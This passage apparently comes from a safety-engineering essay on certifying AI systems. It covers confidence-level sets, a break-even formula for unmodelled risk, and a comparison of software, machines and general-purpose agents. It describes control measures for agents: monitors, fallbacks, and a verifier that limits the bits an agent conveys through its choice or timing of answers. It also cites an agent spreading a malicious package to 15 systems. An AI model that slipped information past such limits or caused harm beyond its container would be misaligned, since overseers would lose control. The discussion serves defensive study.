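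For a certificate, the sets can come from confidence levels. In another of Hill's examples, the estimated failure probability of a reactor component lies between 0.0002 and 0.0005 at 95 per cent confidence, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 at 99 per cent. If the threshold is 0.0006, the component passes at 95 per cent confidence but fails at 99 per cent. A regulator could accept 95 per cent for a part whose failure stops production and require 99 per cent for one whose failure releases radiation.

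Climate scientists face a similar choice when they report findings, because they can have more confidence in a wider range, but it is less precise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches both probabilities and levels of confidence to its conclusions. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, work out how to use both in a decision. In a separate paper, they proposed making the panel's language of confidence and likelihood more systematic. A critic recommended against adopting the proposal, and they defended it in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025).

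Nested sets might also ease the problem of learning from complete ignorance. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes a rule under which someone who receives new information keeps the conditional beliefs they hold with more confidence and gives up only those they hold with less. According to Hill, this avoids the trouble existing rules have with complete ignorance. A certifier who used the rule would still have to defend the initial ranking of beliefs by confidence.

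A developer could mislead readers by quoting only the narrowest row, advertising the robot's 0.005 and leaving the 0.080 in an appendix. Someone could also run the verifier first and decide afterwards how much confidence the stakes require. The hospital can prevent this by fixing the required set for each kind of task before anyone computes a bound.

A harder problem arises when the stakes are highest. In the version Hill studies most closely, the stakes of an act are its worst possible consequence. Engineers can say roughly how bad that is for a delivery robot, but nobody has a convincing limit for a general-purpose agent with internet access. The rule would therefore always require the widest set for such an agent, which gives a bound of 1. Reporting several widths doesn't lower the bound for the harms that worry people most. At best it shows that no sufficiently trusted set supports approval.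 Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, treats preferences as indeterminate when confidence falls short of the stakes. A gate could similarly return "undecided" and pass the case to people who can postpone it or gather evidence.

### The break-even width

Instead of choosing a width, the certifier can work out how much width the certificate can stand. With a modelled probability of harm $p$ and a threshold $\tau$, the contamination model gives the largest share of probability that can go unmodelled:

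$$\epsilon^*=\frac{\tau-p}{1-p}.$$

For $\tau=0.0001$ and $p=0.000001$, this *break-even width* is 0.000099, or about one in ten thousand. It depends only on the certificate, so calculating it requires no judgement about how wrong the model might be. Readers who think the unmodelled share could exceed $\epsilon^*$ should reject the system, while those who can defend a smaller figure can accept it.

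The formula assumes that harm is certain outside the model. If a monitor, a fallback or a physical limit keeps the probability of harm there to at most $h$, with $h$ greater than $p$, the break-even width becomes $(\tau-p)/(h-p)$:

| Threshold | Harm in the model | Harm outside the model, at most | Break-even width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0090 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000099 |
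| 0.0001 | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0199 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

Reducing the modelled risk from one in a million to zero hardly changes the width. The monitor and fallback from the earlier example, with $h=0.0199$, make it fifty times larger. If harm outside the model has a probability of at most one in a thousand, the certificate still holds with nearly 10 per cent doubt about the model. So once the modelled risk is well below the threshold, engineers should probably stop refining the model and work on what happens when it's wrong.

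One way to defend a share as small as one in ten thousand for an open-ended AI system would be to count past occasions on which something happened that the model didn't allow. As with harmless deliveries, a 95 per cent limit of 0.0001 requires about 30,000 comparable, independent periods of use with no such event, or about 47,000 with one. If people notice only half of such events, a record with no observed events has to be twice as long.

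Anthropic's experience suggests how hard this would be. The disputed assumption was simple: a test machine had no internet connection. Two specialist companies were responsible for it, and neither noticed for months that it was false. An open-ended agent relies on many assumptions that are harder to state, about what people will do with its output and what other software it will encounter. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so the earlier periods may not be comparable.

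If most surprises were harmless, $h$ would be much lower than 1, which is plausible for an assistant that can only display text about recipes. For an agent attacking computer systems, using the rates in Anthropic's replication for $h$ would raise the tolerable share only from 0.000099 to about 0.00012 at 80 per cent, or 0.00033 at 30 per cent. Those rates are also averages over one kind of failure, and $h$ has to cover the worst kind.

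I don't see how the defender could establish one in ten thousand for such an agent at present.

 The evidence would have to cover surprises that nobody has described yet, and the available records are short, incomplete and mostly about earlier models.

The break-even width can also be misleading if it is reported without the period it covers. If new surprises can occur at each of 1,000 steps and the threshold of 0.0001 applies to the whole run, the tolerable share per step is about one in ten million, even if the model assigns harm a probability of zero.

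### Software, machines and general-purpose agents

How well these designs work depends mostly on what the system can affect:

| | Software component | Bounded physical system | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Reject the input or exit | Stop, pull over or land | Stopping may leave harmful effects running elsewhere |
| Baseline for added risk | The previous version of the program | The machine switched off | Hard to define once other people and systems have reacted |
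| Typical assumption | The processor behaves as modelled | Disturbances and wear stay within stated limits | Isolation and permissions hold |
| Widest set that matters | Every permitted input | Stated disturbances and component failures | No agreed limit |
| Harm outside the model | Depends on what the software controls | Limited by weight, speed and location | May be close to certain in the worst case |

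Conditional and comparative certificates work well for software components. A proof that a program won't crash covers every permitted input, so it needs no renewal while the program and its surroundings stay the same. The remaining doubt is about the processor, the operating system and the specification. Many programs share these, so it is worth the effort to examine them closely, and a bound of one in ten thousand may be defensible.

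For bounded physical systems, an informative certificate depends mostly on the fallback. A light, slow robot that stops when its monitor raises an alarm can have a low $h$ even if its engineers understand little about the people around it. An electricity grid needs a more elaborate fallback, since cutting the power can itself cause harm.

Certificates help least with general-purpose agents. The malicious package did its damage within an hour, in runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a certificate renewed every hour could have come too late. Switching off the agent would not have removed the package from the 15 systems. A certificate for the agent's surroundings is more promising, because people can inspect the hardware and software to check, for example, that a machine has no route to the internet.

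Isolating the agent isn't enough if people use what it produces. Ammann suggests a way to limit the agent's influence through its answers. The verifier accepts an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is correct, meets the safety specification and is the only solution to the problem. The agent can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit, and the verifier has only two outcomes to consider, whatever the agent's aims.

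The bound gets harder to compute as the agent gains freedom. An agent that can choose among a million acceptable answers can convey about 20 bits through its choice, and the verifier may have to consider the consequences of each answer. The timing of an answer can also carry information, so the system would have to release answers on a fixed schedule. Ammann would accept a limit on the information in the agent's choice when it is too hard to prove that only one answer is acceptable. This could work for a timetable or a mathematical proof, but a request for business advice has no single correct answer, and the people who follow the advice are outside the container.
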